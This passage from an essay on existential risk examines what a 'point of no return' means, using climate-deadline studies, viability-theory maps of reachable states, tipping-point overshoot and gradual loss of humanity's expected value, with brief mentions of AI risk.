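Davis also raised an objection that the word "we" does not resolve. People influence history in such complicated ways that there is probably no identifiable moment when their influence runs out. If there were one, it would be surprising and need explaining. The post did mention at the end that influence might disappear gradually over several years, and that the loss might have begun long ago. Davis thought this gradual loss was the underlying reality and that a single date could only approximate it.

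Davis argued that someone pessimistic about aligning AI should place most of the loss in the past. On that view, some of it came when OpenAI was founded, and some in 1960, when the mathematician Norbert Wiener did not drop everything else to work on the problem. One could go back as far as the ancient Greeks, who failed to discover natural selection. Another participant proposed 1837, supposing that alignment is impossible and that the world might have avoided AI if Charles Babbage, who designed an early mechanical computer, had kept quiet.

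Kokotajlo replied that the definition excludes this. It measures the loss against the influence the group has now, so the point of no return comes when the group loses most of its remaining influence, however much it used to have.

The two positions are compatible, as an example with invented figures shows. Suppose the best available plan could have reduced the probability of catastrophe by 40 percentage points in 1960 and by 5 in 2020, and that this influence falls to 0.2 points by 2030. On these figures, Davis is right that most of the loss, 35 points, came before 2020. Kokotajlo is also right that people in 2020 stand to lose 96% of their remaining influence within ten years. A historian asking where things went wrong needs the whole series, but someone choosing a plan in 2020 can't recover the 35 points already lost.

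A drawback of Kokotajlo's baseline is that, if influence declines steadily, the date of the point of no return depends on the year one starts from. Suppose influence halves every five years. Then 95% of it disappears in about 22 years, so an observer who starts in 2000 dates the point of no return to 2022, and one who starts in 2020 dates it to 2042. They will agree only if influence collapses at a particular time, for instance because a rival releases a system that nobody can recall. Davis's demand for an explanation is therefore reasonable. A date that does not depend on the starting year requires either a reason to expect such a collapse or a fixed standard, such as "less than a 1% chance of success".

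### Impossible, too costly or too slow

People often explain a point of no return by saying that what follows it is irreversible, but that word has the same ambiguity. In one sense everything is irreversible, because time runs in one direction. *Two Conceptions of Irreversible Environmental Harm* (2008), by the legal scholar Cass Sunstein, gives the example of someone who plays tennis instead of working and never gets that afternoon back. Whether an act counts as irreversible depends partly on how one describes it. A government that builds a highway in May can remove it later, but it can never use the land for something else that May. To be useful, the word has to refer to an earlier condition and the prospects of returning to it.

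In *The Concept of Irreversibility* (2007), the philosopher Neil Manson distinguishes thermodynamic, medical and economic senses of "irreversible". For each sense, Manson asks what it applies to and whether it only describes a change or also partly evaluates it. It helps to sort points of no return by what prevents going back. Going back may be physically impossible, require more than anyone is willing to give up, or take too long to help.

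Death is the clearest case of a change that is impossible to reverse. Sunstein notes that when air pollution kills 200 people a year, no later policy can recover those losses. Buhr, Lenzi and colleagues (2024), in *The concepts of irreversibility and reversibility in research on anthropogenic environmental changes*, call this kind of irreversibility "categorical" and include species extinction. They add that proponents of "de-extinction" technologies claim they can reverse even extinction, so some changes that look irreversible may be so only with present means.

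Sunstein suggests that reversible and irreversible changes lie on a continuum, and that the usual question is how much it would cost to go back. People can restore a lost forest, though sometimes only at a prohibitive price. Economists also use "irreversible" for sunk costs, meaning spending that nobody can recover, such as money for advertising. In that sense, a remedy can be irreversible too. A country that builds new power stations to cut its emissions cannot get the money back if climate change turns out milder than it feared. Irreversibility alone therefore does not settle what to do, since there may be irreversible losses whether or not a country acts.

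Calling a change irreversible because of its cost can also hide a decision. Buhr and colleagues point out that the term may express a deliberate judgement by those involved that the effects are too costly to reverse. A government that declares a poisoned lake beyond recovery may mean only that it will not pay to clean it. Another government with a larger budget could find that the lake had never passed the point of no return.

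Whether recovery is too slow depends on what it is compared with. Buhr and colleagues quote two standards from the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), the United Nations body that assesses climate science. In the IPCC's fifth assessment report, a change was irreversible if natural recovery would take substantially longer than the change had taken. The sixth report instead compares recovery with "the time scale of interest". A lake that deteriorates over 20 years and needs 200 to recover has changed irreversibly by the older definition. By the newer one, the change is irreversible for a planner who looks 50 years ahead, but not for someone concerned with the next 5,000. Some climate researchers separate a "political" horizon of less than a century from an "ethical" one of 1,000 or 10,000 years. The longer horizon is the natural choice for assessing humanity's long-term potential,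 and on it many losses that no living person will see repaired still count as reversible.

Researchers often discuss whether a change is reversible without defining the term. Buhr and colleagues examined 91 scientific articles in which reversibility or irreversibility played a substantial part, and about three quarters gave no definition. Their review covered only natural-science research on human-caused environmental change, so it does not show whether writers on existential risk define these terms more often.

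A definition also has to say who might do the reversing. Pols and Romijn (2013), in *Irreversible Social Change*, build this in. For them, a change is irreversible for a particular party if it meets three conditions:

- its effects will probably last for that party's lifetime or longer;
- the party lacks the capacities and resources to undo them, and cannot acquire them;
- the change destroys something that the party has reason to think nothing can replace, or creates something without an equivalent.

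By this definition, a new law can be irreversible for a citizen but not for the government that passed it. Pols and Romijn also discuss 99-year leases that the government of Tanzania gave to foreign investors. Such a lease may not be irreversible for the country, which will outlast it, but it is for a farmer who loses access to the land. Pols and Romijn call a change "locally irreversible" if some community cannot undo it but a larger effort could, as with large-scale deforestation that only international cooperation could repair. A change is "universally irreversible" if all of humanity could not undo it, as when a language dies with its last speaker, which is one of their examples.

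The phrase "cannot acquire them" matters as much as the phrase about present capacities, because a village without money to restore its forest has not reached a point of no return if it could raise the money in time. Irreversible harms can also damage a community's ability to acquire new means. Pols and Romijn argue that such harms often leave a community with fewer resources to resist or repair the next one, which makes further losses more likely. A series of local losses could then reduce recoverability even if the community might easily have survived any one of them.

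Their condition about replacement raises the question of what counts as going back. Someone could rebuild a destroyed Eiffel Tower, but people who valued the original would not regard the loss as reversed. Sunstein describes a similar irreversibility, the loss of things so distinctive that neither money nor a substitute can make up for them. A point of no return for humanity is different, because a good future need not restore what the past contained. The loss of a language or a species can be strictly irreversible without bringing humanity any closer to such a point, unless something important to recovery depended on it.

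### The last year to start

Climate researchers have used these dependencies to calculate dates. In *On determining the point of no return in climate change*, van Zalinge, Feng and colleagues (2017) borrowed a method from viability theory, the mathematics of keeping a system within acceptable limits. They required a 90% probability that warming in 2100 would be within 2°C of the pre-industrial level, and specified the strongest policy available. The point of no return is the first year in which starting even that policy would be too late to meet the requirement.

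Van Zalinge and colleagues applied this to PlaSim, a simplified model of the global climate. They first assumed that people could control the concentration of greenhouse gases directly and bring it down towards 400 parts per million over about a century. On an intermediate emissions path, the point of no return was then 2055. In a more realistic calculation, people could control only their emissions, which fell by about 63% every 25 years once action began, and the point of no return was 2026. The date is earlier mainly because carbon dioxide stays in the air for a long time, so concentrations keep rising for a while after emissions start to fall. The lowest emissions path had no point of no return, since those emissions already fell fast enough. The researchers warn against attaching much importance to the exact years from such a simple model.

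Aengenheyster, Feng and colleagues (2018), in *The point of no return for climate action*, made the calculation more realistic. They fitted a small model of carbon dioxide and temperature to the results of a large collection of climate models, and added random variation to reproduce the spread among them. They assumed that emissions grow by 1% a year until action starts, after which the share of renewable energy rises from its 2015 level of 14% by a fixed number of percentage points a year. The probability of success is the fraction of runs in which warming in 2100 does not exceed the target.

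The table gives their results for a target of 2 K. Each entry is the year by which action has to start for the chance of success shown at the top. "Negative emissions" means removing large amounts of carbon dioxide from the air later in the century.

| Action after the starting year | 95% chance | 90% chance | 67% chance | 50% chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Renewable share rises 2 points a year | 2022 | 2026 | 2035 | 2040 |
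| The same, with strong negative emissions | 2030 | 2033 | 2042 | 2046 |
| Renewable share rises 5 points a year | 2032 | 2036 | 2045 | 2050 |
| Fossil emissions stop at once | 2038 | 2042 | 2051 | 2056 |

The dates span 34 years, even though the climate and the target are the same. Much of the difference comes from how fast the policy raises the renewable share. Going from 14% to 100% takes 43 years at 2 percentage points a year and about 17 years at 5. A society that can manage the faster rate can therefore start ten years later and still have a 67% chance of meeting the target.

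Such a society might not exist. The renewable share rose only from 13.55% to 14% between 2005 and 2015, so even 2 points a year would have been more than forty times as fast. Aengenheyster and colleagues call this policy "moderate" but acknowledge that it is ambitious. They include the last row as a physical limit, since no government could do what it describes. Anyone who cites 2051 as the point of no return is assuming a capability that nobody has.

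The top row shows the effect of risk tolerance alone. Someone who insists on a 95% chance of success has to start by 2022, while someone who accepts an even chance can wait until 2040. The chance of success falls a little with each year of delay, and 2035 is the year it reaches 67%. That threshold is a convention, like the value of α in Greaves's definition, and doesn't mark any change in the climate itself. After five more years the chance has fallen to 47%, which is a serious loss but still leaves a chance worth acting on.

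Aengenheyster and colleagues also calculate a carbon budget, the total carbon that people can emit from 2015 onwards. For a 67% chance of staying within 2 K, it is 424 billion tonnes. The budget depends on the target, the climate and the acceptable risk, but not on how quickly people can cut emissions, so converting it into a deadline requires an assumption about what they can do. In an earlier study that they cite, Thomas Stocker calculated that 2 K would become unachievable after 2017 if emissions could fall by only 5% a year. He assumed a different policy and did not allow for uncertainty about the climate, so his date does not directly contradict 2035.

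The dates are much earlier for a stricter target. For a 67% chance of staying within 1.5 K, the starting year was 2018 at 2 points a year and 2027 at 5. Measuring warming from the eighteenth century instead of the late nineteenth adds 0.13 K to the warming so far, which alone moved one of the 1.5 K deadlines from 2022 to 2016. Varying the model's physical parameters usually moved the dates by a few years, whereas a faster policy or a greater tolerance for risk could move them by ten or more.

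These results are from 2018. Emissions and technology since then would shift every entry, so the table is more useful for comparing policies than as a list of current deadlines. Aengenheyster and colleagues also thought their dates might be slightly optimistic, partly because they represented gases other than carbon dioxide only roughly. The year 2022 has passed, which in the study's terms closes one route to a 95% chance of success but does not mean that 2 K is out of reach.

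### Reaction time and time left

The starting dates in the table already allow for the years that a policy takes to work. Lenton, Rockström and colleagues (2019), in *Climate tipping points*, make this delay explicit in a formula for how serious an emergency is:

E = p × D × τ / T

Here p is the probability of a bad outcome and D is the damage it would do, so p × D is the risk as insurers define it. Tau (τ) is the time people need to react to a warning, and T is the time they have left to prevent the outcome. If τ is larger than T, they have lost control.

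Suppose there is a 20% chance of damage worth 100 units, an effective response takes 30 years (τ), and 40 years remain (T). Then τ/T is 0.75 and E is 15. People can wait at most ten years, after which T is 30, the ratio is 1, and they have to begin at once. After another ten years of inaction, the ratio is 1.5 and E is 30. A response begun then would arrive ten years late, even though the bad outcome is still 20 years away or more. If an invention then cut the reaction time to 15 years, the ratio would fall back to 0.75, and people would regain control even though the danger had not changed.

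Lenton and colleagues were writing about tipping points, levels beyond which part of the climate system moves to a different state even if left to itself. They estimated that bringing net emissions to zero would take at least 30 years. They argued that the time left to prevent tipping might already have shrunk towards zero, so people might already have lost control of whether it happens. This was a judgement in a short commentary. They did not calculate the time left for any particular ice sheet or forest, and their conclusion may be right for only some of them.

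The formula works better as a test of whether time remains than as a guide to where effort should go. In the example, E continues to rise after the ratio passes 1, and it reaches 600 when one year remains. By then a 30-year prevention programme is useless, and the effort would do more good in preparing for the damage or shortening the reaction time. The formula also assumes one response with one duration, while real responses are often partial. A five-year measure might not prevent the outcome but could delay it long enough for a slower measure to succeed.

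It can also be too late to prevent an outcome but not too late to affect how bad it is. Lenton and colleagues give the example of the Greenland ice sheet. Models suggest that 1.5 °C of warming could make its loss inevitable, which would raise the sea by about 7 metres. At that temperature the melting might take 10,000 years, but above 2 °C it could take less than 1,000. A generation that could no longer save the ice would still affect the time available for people on the coasts to move.

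## Which states can still be reached from which

A starting date, such as 2035 for cutting emissions, applies to one policy and one present state. Control theory, the mathematics of steering systems that change over time, can be used to map every possible state at once. The map separates the states from which people could still reach an acceptable future, given the means they have, from those where they could not.

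### Staying and reaching

*Topology of sustainable management of dynamical systems with desirable states* (Heitzig, Kittel and colleagues, 2016) presents the most detailed map of this kind, which came from studying how to keep the Earth within environmental and social limits. The map requires four things. The state is a set of numbers that describes the system at one moment, such as the stock of fish in a lake and the number of boats. The default course is the path the system follows if nobody intervenes. Management is the set of other paths that people could put it on. The desirable region is the set of acceptable states, which people have to choose by their own values because it cannot be derived from the mathematics.

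Heitzig and colleagues picture a boat on a river that is partly in sunshine and partly in darkness. The current represents the default course, rowing represents management, and the sunny water represents the desirable region. The crew can row upstream where the current is slow, but they cannot get back up a rapid once the boat has gone down it.

Two sets of states do most of the work. Both come from viability theory, the branch of mathematics that van Zalinge and colleagues used for their climate deadlines. Kittel, Koch and colleagues (2017), in *Operationalization of Topology of Sustainable Management to Estimate Qualitatively Different Regions*, define them as follows:

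- The viability kernel of a region contains every state in it from which at least one policy keeps the system inside the region for ever.
- The capture basin of a target contains every state from which at least one policy brings the system to the target in a finite time.

A point of no return is the edge of either the viability kernel or the capture basin, and the two edges can lie in different places. For example, a country might be unable to avoid ten years of hunger but still able to reach lasting prosperity afterwards. It would then be outside the viability kernel of acceptable conditions but inside the capture basin of prosperity. Neither set identifies the best policy. According to *Viability Theory* (2018), a note from the French environmental research institute Irstea, the aim is to find all the solutions that satisfy the constraints, which leaves people room to negotiate over them.

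### From shelter to trench

Heitzig and colleagues classify every state by what people could still achieve from it. The table lists their regions in order of falling hope.

| Region | Acceptable today? | What people can still achieve |
|---|---|---|
| Shelter | Yes | Conditions stay acceptable for ever without any management |
| Glade | Yes | They can reach a shelter, and conditions stay acceptable on the way |
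| Lake | Yes | They can keep conditions acceptable by endless management, or reach a shelter by passing through unacceptable conditions |
| Rest of the upstream | Yes or no | They can reach a shelter, but cannot avoid a period of unacceptable conditions |
| Backwater | Yes | They can keep conditions acceptable by endless management, but can never reach a shelter |
| Rest of the downstream | Yes or no | They can reach a backwater, but not a shelter |
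| Eddy | Yes or no | They can restore acceptable conditions again and again, but never keep them |
| Abyss | Yes or no | They cannot avoid ending in a trench |
| Trench | No | They can never restore acceptable conditions |

The upstream contains every state from which people can reach a shelter, including the shelters themselves, glades and lakes. Backwaters belong to the downstream. A system can fall from the upstream to the downstream, and from there to an eddy, an abyss or a trench, but people cannot bring it back up with the given means.

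One system can therefore have several points of no return. When the system leaves the upstream, people can no longer reach a state in which conditions stay acceptable without intervention. When it leaves the downstream, they can no longer secure permanently acceptable conditions. When it enters a trench, they can no longer make conditions acceptable even briefly. Anyone who says it is too late should specify which of these losses they mean.

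The abyss is the most deceptive region because some of its states can be acceptable. Heitzig and colleagues illustrate this with a model of two industries that make the same product, such as electricity, one with dirty technology and one with clean. Each becomes cheaper as it gains experience, so the leader tends to extend its lead. The only management option is a subsidy that halves the clean technology's cost factor, and a state is acceptable while dirty production is below a limit. While both industries are young, dirty production can be well within that limit. But if the dirty industry is already too far ahead for the subsidy to overcome, no permitted policy can stop its production from eventually exceeding the limit and staying there.

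Heitzig and colleagues find an eddy in their version of a model that economists used to explain the rise and fall of Easter Island's population. People harvest a forest, and managers can switch between two harvest rates. For some parameter values, the managers can repeatedly restore an acceptable population, but each recovery leads to another decline. Heitzig and colleagues expect eddies to be much rarer in reality, where processes such as soil degradation are not usually cyclical.

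### Safety now or freedom later

Heitzig and colleagues' example of a backwater is a "machine world", in which humanity controls nature in minute detail. Humanity can keep conditions acceptable for ever, but it can never stop managing them, because it has changed the ecosystem irreversibly and no shelter is within reach.

"For ever" here assumes that management never fails. If a fatal lapse had a one in a thousand chance of happening each year, the machine world would have a 37% chance of lasting 1,000 years and about one chance in 22,000 of lasting 10,000. Nearly all the expected value of a future that could have lasted a billion years would be lost, even though everyone alive might be living well. On Greaves's definition, entering such a world could be an existential catastrophe. The classification does not distinguish it from a machine world with a tiny and falling failure rate, which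 could keep much more of that value.

In one of the models, two kinds of plant compete for a field, and the farmers need plants to cover at least 65% of it. The less productive plant covers only 52% under normal harvesting, but 79% while a quota is in force. The more productive plant would cover 79% without a quota, but to establish it the farmers have to go through a period when the soil suits neither plant and both grow poorly. They can rely on the quota for uninterrupted good harvests, or accept some bad ones and be safe afterwards. People in a lake face this kind of choice, which Heitzig and colleagues call the lake dilemma and regard as particularly nasty. Whether the farmers face it depends on how much cover they need. If 45% were enough, the field would already be a shelter without a quota.

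In other dilemmas, the choice is between safety or comfort now and a wider range of options later:

- In a glade, conditions may be better or offer more options than in the nearby shelter, but they will deteriorate if management stops.
- In a port dilemma, a move improves conditions but cannot be undone, so people give up options. Expanding industrial farming might raise welfare while destroying biodiversity that later generations would have wanted.
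- In a dock dilemma, people are already safe but could reach a better shelter by crossing unsafe water. Heitzig and colleagues mention introducing a promising technology with unknown risks across the whole planet.

The map shows which choices a group has, but not which it should make. A group that always stays in its present shelter will never lose it, but might never reach the futures that make humanity's potential so large.

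### Computing the regions

Researchers can often draw the boundaries by hand when a model has only one or two variables. For larger models, Kittel and colleagues use an algorithm by Patrick Saint-Pierre. It covers the desirable region with a grid of points and calculates where each available policy would take the system from each point in one short step. It deletes every point from which all policies lead out of the region. It then deletes every point from which all policies lead either out of the region or to a deleted point, and repeats this until there are no more points to delete. The remaining points approximate the viability kernel. For a capture basin, the algorithm starts with the target and repeatedly adds the points from which at least one policy reaches the growing set in one step.

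The approximation of the viability kernel generally includes some points outside the true kernel, so on a coarse grid some doomed states will look safe. A finer grid reduces the error but soon requires a great deal of computation. With 100 values for each variable, a model with three variables needs a million points and one with ten needs 10<sup>20</sup>.

Kittel and colleagues applied the method to a model whose three variables were the excess carbon in the air, world economic output, and accumulated knowledge of renewable energy. A state was acceptable if its carbon was below a limit corresponding to 450 parts per million and its economic output was at least that of the year 2000. Management could halve the basic growth rate of the economy, from 3% to 1.5% a year, or halve the cost of renewable energy relative to fossil fuels.

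On their estimates, the world of about 2015 was in a lake, where people had two options. They could support renewables, exceed the carbon limit for a while and eventually reach a shelter, or they could stay within the limits by restraining growth for ever. No mixture of the two policies led to a shelter without exceeding the carbon limit, and one of the options would disappear if people waited too long. The researchers guessed some of the model's numbers very roughly, so the result is more useful for showing how the method works than for judging the world's actual position. Heitzig and colleagues had earlier applied stricter limits, which the world had probably already exceeded, and suggested that the Earth was in the dark part of the upstream.

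The strength of management also determined which regions existed. If the low-growth policy could not reduce growth below about 2.95%, eddies replaced the backwater.

### A system that stays the same and becomes lost

A model with one variable shows how this can happen. It is an invented illustration and does not describe any particular system:

dx/dt = x(x − 0.3)(1 − x) + u

Here x is the health of a system, from 0 (ruined) to 1 (fully healthy), dx/dt is the rate at which it changes, and u is the help available. A state is acceptable if x is at least 0.2. Without help, health falls towards 0 if it is below 0.3 and recovers towards 1 if it is above 0.3, so the tipping point is 0.3.

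Help raises the rate of change at every level, so a system can recover from a lower level than it could without help. The table shows how this moves the point of no return.

| Help available (u) | Point of no return | System at 0.24 | System at 0.26 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.300 | Lost | Lost |
| 0.005 | 0.275 | Lost | Lost |
| 0.010 | 0.246 | Lost | Recoverable |
| 0.015 | 0.209 | Recoverable | Recoverable |
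| 0.020 | None | Recoverable | Recoverable |

The last row has no point of no return because the fastest unaided decline is about 0.0193, at a health of roughly 0.14. Any help greater than that outweighs the decline at every level of health. Recovery can still be very slow. With u at 0.02, a ruined system takes about 110 units of time to climb back to 0.30, compared with about 20 with u at 0.03.

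With u at 0.01, the states above 0.30 are a shelter, those from 0.246 to 0.30 are a glade, those from 0.20 to 0.246 are an abyss, and everything below 0.20 is a trench. A system at 0.24 is acceptable but declines even with full help, at first by only 0.0009 per unit of time. It stays acceptable for about 14 units, compared with about 3 without help, and then keeps sinking towards 0.04. The extra 11 units are useful only if people use them to find more help, and they need more the longer they wait. Slightly more than 0.0109 is enough at 0.24, but once the system has sunk to 0.22 they need more than 0.0137.

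A system's present condition can also make its prospects look worse than they are. If the available help is 0.018, a system at 0.19 is already unacceptable but can still recover.

A system with health of 0.26 that receives help of 0.01 reaches 0.30 in about 8 units of time and then needs no more help. If a budget cut reduces the help to 0.005 while health is still 0.26, the system is lost, but someone who measured only health would find no difference between the day before the cut and the day after.

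The means of help can also shrink slowly. Suppose the helpers spend 0.0077, just enough to hold the system at 0.26, and the most they could spend starts at 0.01 and falls by 0.0001 a year. By the table's method, the system is recoverable until the maximum falls below 0.0077, after 23 years. The true point of no return comes after about 17 years. If the helpers begin a rescue later than that, even maximum spending will fall too low before the system reaches safety. Health does not change during those 17 years, and the maximum falls only slightly each year. The boundary is sharp, but it separates combinations of health and help, so a gradual decline in help can carry the system across it.

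The six-year error comes from assuming the amount of help stays fixed. Heitzig and colleagues' framework can avoid it by making that amount part of the state, but this requires a rule for how it will change. Nobody has such a rule for political will or public trust.

The map also depends on knowing how the system behaves. If the tipping point without help were 0.32 instead of 0.30, the point of no return with help of 0.01 would be about 0.269. The system at 0.26 would have been lost from the start, and helpers who relied on the wrong model would have learned this only when their rescue failed. The theory also assumes that a single group controls the system. Where several groups pursue different goals, the set of states that humanity could reach by cooperating will be larger than the set that any one group can reach alone.

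### Crossing a tipping point and coming back

Many people use "tipping point" and "point of no return" as if they meant the same thing. *Tipping points in complex ecological systems* (Hastings, Petrovskii and colleagues, 2026) notes that definitions of a tipping point often add irreversibility to the basic idea that a small change in conditions can have a large effect. In the Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to review of climate tipping points* (2021), the hazards researcher Hannah Cloke said, "By definition, once a tipping point is surpassed there is no coming back," but the research she was discussing suggests otherwise.

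Climate scientists usually define a tipping point as a level of pressure on a system, such as an amount of global warming. In the model above, crossing a tipping point need not be final. If a steady harmful pressure replaces the help, u becomes negative, and a healthy state can persist only while the pressure is below a tipping point of about 0.085. A pressure of 0.1 is above that level but takes about 21 units of time to push a fully healthy system down to 0.30, while a pressure of 0.2 takes only about 5. If the pressure stops before the system reaches 0.30, the system recovers unaided.

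Ritchie, Clarke and colleagues (2021), in *Overshooting tipping point thresholds in a changing climate*, found the same pattern in simple models of four parts of the climate system. One was the Atlantic overturning circulation, a system of currents that carries warm water north, which they assumed would eventually collapse if warming stayed above 4 °C. In one run, warming exceeded that level by only 1 °C but took about 3,500 years to settle at 1.5 °C, and the circulation collapsed. In another, warming exceeded it by 2 °C but settled after 1,150 years, and the circulation weakened severely and then recovered.

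For brief, small overshoots, they use a rule that *Inverse-square law between time and amplitude for crossing tipping thresholds* (2017) had introduced. The system does not tip if

χ < 16τ² / t²

Here t is the time spent above the threshold, and τ is the time the system takes to recover from a small disturbance at the temperature where warming finally settles. χ is the peak excess over the threshold divided by the difference between the threshold and that final temperature. Suppose the threshold is 4 °C, warming settles at 1.5 °C, and τ is 50 years. If warming peaks at 4.4 °C, χ is 0.16 and temperatures can safely stay above the threshold for up to 500 years. If it peaks at 5.6 °C, the excess is four times as large, χ is 0.64, and the safe limit halves to 250 years.

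The point of no return therefore lies beyond the threshold. How far beyond depends on how slowly the system responds, how fast people can reduce warming and where the temperature settles. Slow systems can overshoot the threshold for longer and still recover. In the 2021 models, an ice cap survived a peak of 5 °C when the temperature returned to 1.5 °C within 120 years, but the Amazon forest did not. With a peak of 3.5 °C and a return that took 350 years, the forest survived and the ice cap disappeared.

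These examples may overstate how much overshoot is tolerable. *The implications of overshooting 1.5 °C on Earth system tipping elements* (Ritchie, Steinert and colleagues, 2026) gives a best estimate of 50 years for the Atlantic circulation to complete its collapse, with a range from 15 to 300. At 50 years, the circulation would be much less tolerant of a long overshoot than the 2021 runs suggest. Warm-water coral reefs can tolerate almost no overshoot. Their estimated tipping point is 1.2 °C and they respond within about ten years, but warming has already reached about 1.4 °C, according to The Ecologist's *Climate nears tipping points*.

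People may also lack the means to come back in time. The physicist Myles Allen calculated that cooling the planet from 4 °C of warming to 1.5 °C in a century would require removing more than 6 trillion tonnes of carbon dioxide, at a rate 50% faster than people were adding it at the time. According to the 2026 review by Ritchie and colleagues, warming can realistically return to 1.5 °C by 2100 only if it peaks no higher than about 1.8 °C, whereas current policies lead to about 2.6 °C.

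Möller, Högner and colleagues (2024), in *Achieving net zero greenhouse gas emissions critical to limit climate tipping risks*, estimated the chance that at least one of four systems would tip by 2300: the Greenland ice sheet, the West Antarctic ice sheet, the Atlantic circulation and the Amazon. They ran a simplified model with 11,000 combinations of uncertain values. The chance was 45% if the world followed the policies of 2020 until 2100 and only then brought warming back to 1.5 °C. It was about 2% on paths where warming peaked near 1.7 °C and returned below 1.5 °C by 2100.

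The final temperature matters even more in the long run. If warming rose to 1.5 °C and stayed there without any overshoot, the chance of at least one element eventually tipping would be above 50%. Möller and colleagues conclude that warming should return to below 1 °C, and the 2026 review recommends about the same level. Neither can determine when a particular ice sheet will pass the point at which cooling no longer saves it, a question Möller and colleagues leave to future research.

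Interactions between systems could make recovery harder. When one system tips, it can temporarily push another over its threshold, even if warming alone has not crossed that threshold. *A Criterion for Safe Overshoot in Coupled Tipping Systems* (Sinet, Delmeire and colleagues, 2026) shows that the second system may still recover, depending on how strongly the two are connected and how much faster it responds than the first.

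A system can also collapse without crossing a critical level. O'Keeffe and Wieczorek (2019), in *Tipping Phenomena and Points of No Return in Ecosystems*, studied a model of plants and the animals that eat them. The animals thrive if plant growth speeds up slowly, but if it speeds up too fast, the plants become so tall and dense that the animals can no longer feed on them properly and die out, even though a healthy balance was available throughout. Reversing the change in plant growth can save the animals, but only before what O'Keeffe and Wieczorek call a point of no return. They also found cases in which the reversal itself caused the collapse.

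## Whether a loss with no decisive moment can be an existential catastrophe

In *The Precipice*, Ord treats an existential catastrophe as a single decisive event, not a set of events that are bad in sum. A nuclear war that left almost no chance of recovery would qualify, but a century of small mistakes that each made a good future slightly less likely would not, even if it left humanity in the same position. This restriction fits poorly with the gradual shift towards AI control that Ord also describes, and it is inconsistent with the philosopher Atoosa Kasirzadeh's "accumulative" hypothesis about AI risk.

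### Slow, unnoticed and without a decisive event

Michael Aird, writing for Convergence Analysis, observed that discussions of existential risk usually concern events that look like catastrophes, such as a nuclear war or a pandemic from an engineered pathogen. Such events begin at a clear time, unfold quickly and do visible damage. Aird argued that an existential catastrophe needs none of these features, because people can destroy humanity's potential slowly or without noticing.

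Aird's examples come from Ord. If humanity irrevocably gave up further technological progress, it would lock in something like the present state of civilisation, and Ord would count this as an existential catastrophe if much better futures had been possible. Ord also describes "desired dystopias", in which people get the world they wanted. They might never recognise some serious injustice, or they might replace themselves with machines that cannot feel, not realising how much less valuable the machines were.

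The argument succeeds, but it does not refute Ord's restriction, because giving up technology for ever is a decision that a historian could date. Aird also cites a scenario by the AI researcher Paul Christiano, in which there may never be "any discrete point where consensus recognizes that things have gone off the rails". Christiano's claim is about what people recognise, which leaves open whether such a point existed.

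Rejecting the restriction requires another premise, that many small losses can together destroy most of humanity's potential even if none of them does so alone. A defender of the restriction could accept this and still object to calling the combined losses an existential catastrophe. People use the concept to decide what to prevent and to estimate how likely it is, and both tasks are easier with something that happens at a particular time. A set of events also has no natural limits, so given a long enough period, someone could add up unrelated setbacks and call the total a catastrophe.

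Greaves mentions a similar reason for caution about the word "event". It is natural to call the first self-sufficient settlement on another planet an event, but less natural to call humanity's never founding one an event. Something that made such a settlement much less likely could still count as an event. On this usage, a century of drift might be too diffuse to count.

The point about estimates is weak. A forecaster can estimate the chance that humanity will have lost 90% of its present expected value by 2126 without naming the year when this happens. The worry about limits is more serious, because any definition based on the sum of small losses must include the period over which they are summed.

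### Two per cent a year

Suppose humanity loses 2% of its remaining expected value each year. No single year's loss comes close to an existential catastrophe, whether that is defined as losing 50% or 90% of expected value. But the losses compound, so the fraction left after *n* years is 0.98<sup>n</sup>, which falls below a half after about 35 years and below a tenth after about 114.

Greaves's definition in terms of objective chances can handle a loss with no decisive moment because it only compares two dates, but whether the loss counts as an existential catastrophe depends on which dates one chooses. The table shows how long different rates of loss take to reach the two thresholds, and how much is lost in a century at each rate.

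| Loss each year | Years until half is gone | Years until 90% is gone | Lost in 100 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 693 | 2,302 | 10% |
| 1% | 69 | 230 | 63% |
| 2% | 35 | 114 | 87% |
| 5% | 14 | 45 | 99% |

Someone who examines history one century at a time, and requires a loss of 90%, will never find a catastrophe in the 2% case. Each century's loss falls just short of 90%, yet after two centuries more than 98% of the original value is gone. Allowing intervals of any length solves this but creates other problems. Years 0 to 114 then contain a catastrophe, and so do years 1 to 115, although nobody would want to count them as two. The next 114 years of decline after year 114 also destroy 90% of what remains, but that is only 9% of the original value. Long intervals can also hide a temporary loss. If expected value falls from 50 to 4 and returns to 50 thirty years later, comparing the first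 and last years shows no loss.

One could reasonably fix the starting date, allow any later date, and add Greaves's requirement that the loss be permanent. This would give one catastrophe that took 114 years. Its end would still depend on the starting date and the threshold, just as Kokotajlo's point of no return depends on the year from which one measures influence.

The example also has a less obvious problem, which is that people who reason well cannot expect their own estimate of expected value to fall, because it already includes everything they foresee. If they knew for certain that the decline would continue for ever, they would already regard the future as almost worthless. Likewise, once the decline is bound to continue, the objective chance of a good future is already close to zero. The whole loss therefore occurs when the decline becomes unstoppable, which is a decisive event of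 the kind Ord had in mind.

Expected value can fall gradually only if things could have gone better at every stage. Suppose a good future is worth 100, the alternative is worth 0, and humanity starts with an expected value of 50. Each year there is a small chance that people will end the danger and secure the good future. If they fail, expected value falls by 2%. The current expected value must equal the probability-weighted average of next year's possible values, so the chance of success in the first year must be about 1.96% (1.96% of 100 plus 98.04% of 49 is 50). That chance shrinks to about 0.1% a year by the time expected value has fallen to 5.

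On these figures, there is a 53% chance that people will fail for all 114 years. If they do, they will have lost 90% of their expected value without any decisive event, because they only missed a small chance each year. That would leave them as badly off as a coup that reduced expected value from 50 to 5 in one day. Ord's restriction would count only the coup as an existential catastrophe, which seems hard to justify when the term is meant to mark the destruction of potential.

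### Three things called gradual

People use "gradual" for at least three patterns, and only one of them lacks a boundary.

The boundary may be sharp even though nobody knows where it is. Suppose a rescue will work if it starts before some deadline, which is equally likely to fall at any time between year 10 and year 30. The chance that a rescue will still work falls by 5 percentage points a year, from 100% in year 10 to zero in year 30. This decline is gradual only because nobody knows the deadline. If the deadline is the end of year 17, a rescue will succeed if it starts in year 16 but fail if it starts in year 18.

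Much of the smooth decline in Aengenheyster and colleagues' climate deadlines is probably of this kind. The random variation they include partly represents disagreement among climate models, whereas the real climate responds in one particular way. With better knowledge of that response, part of the decline could become abrupt.

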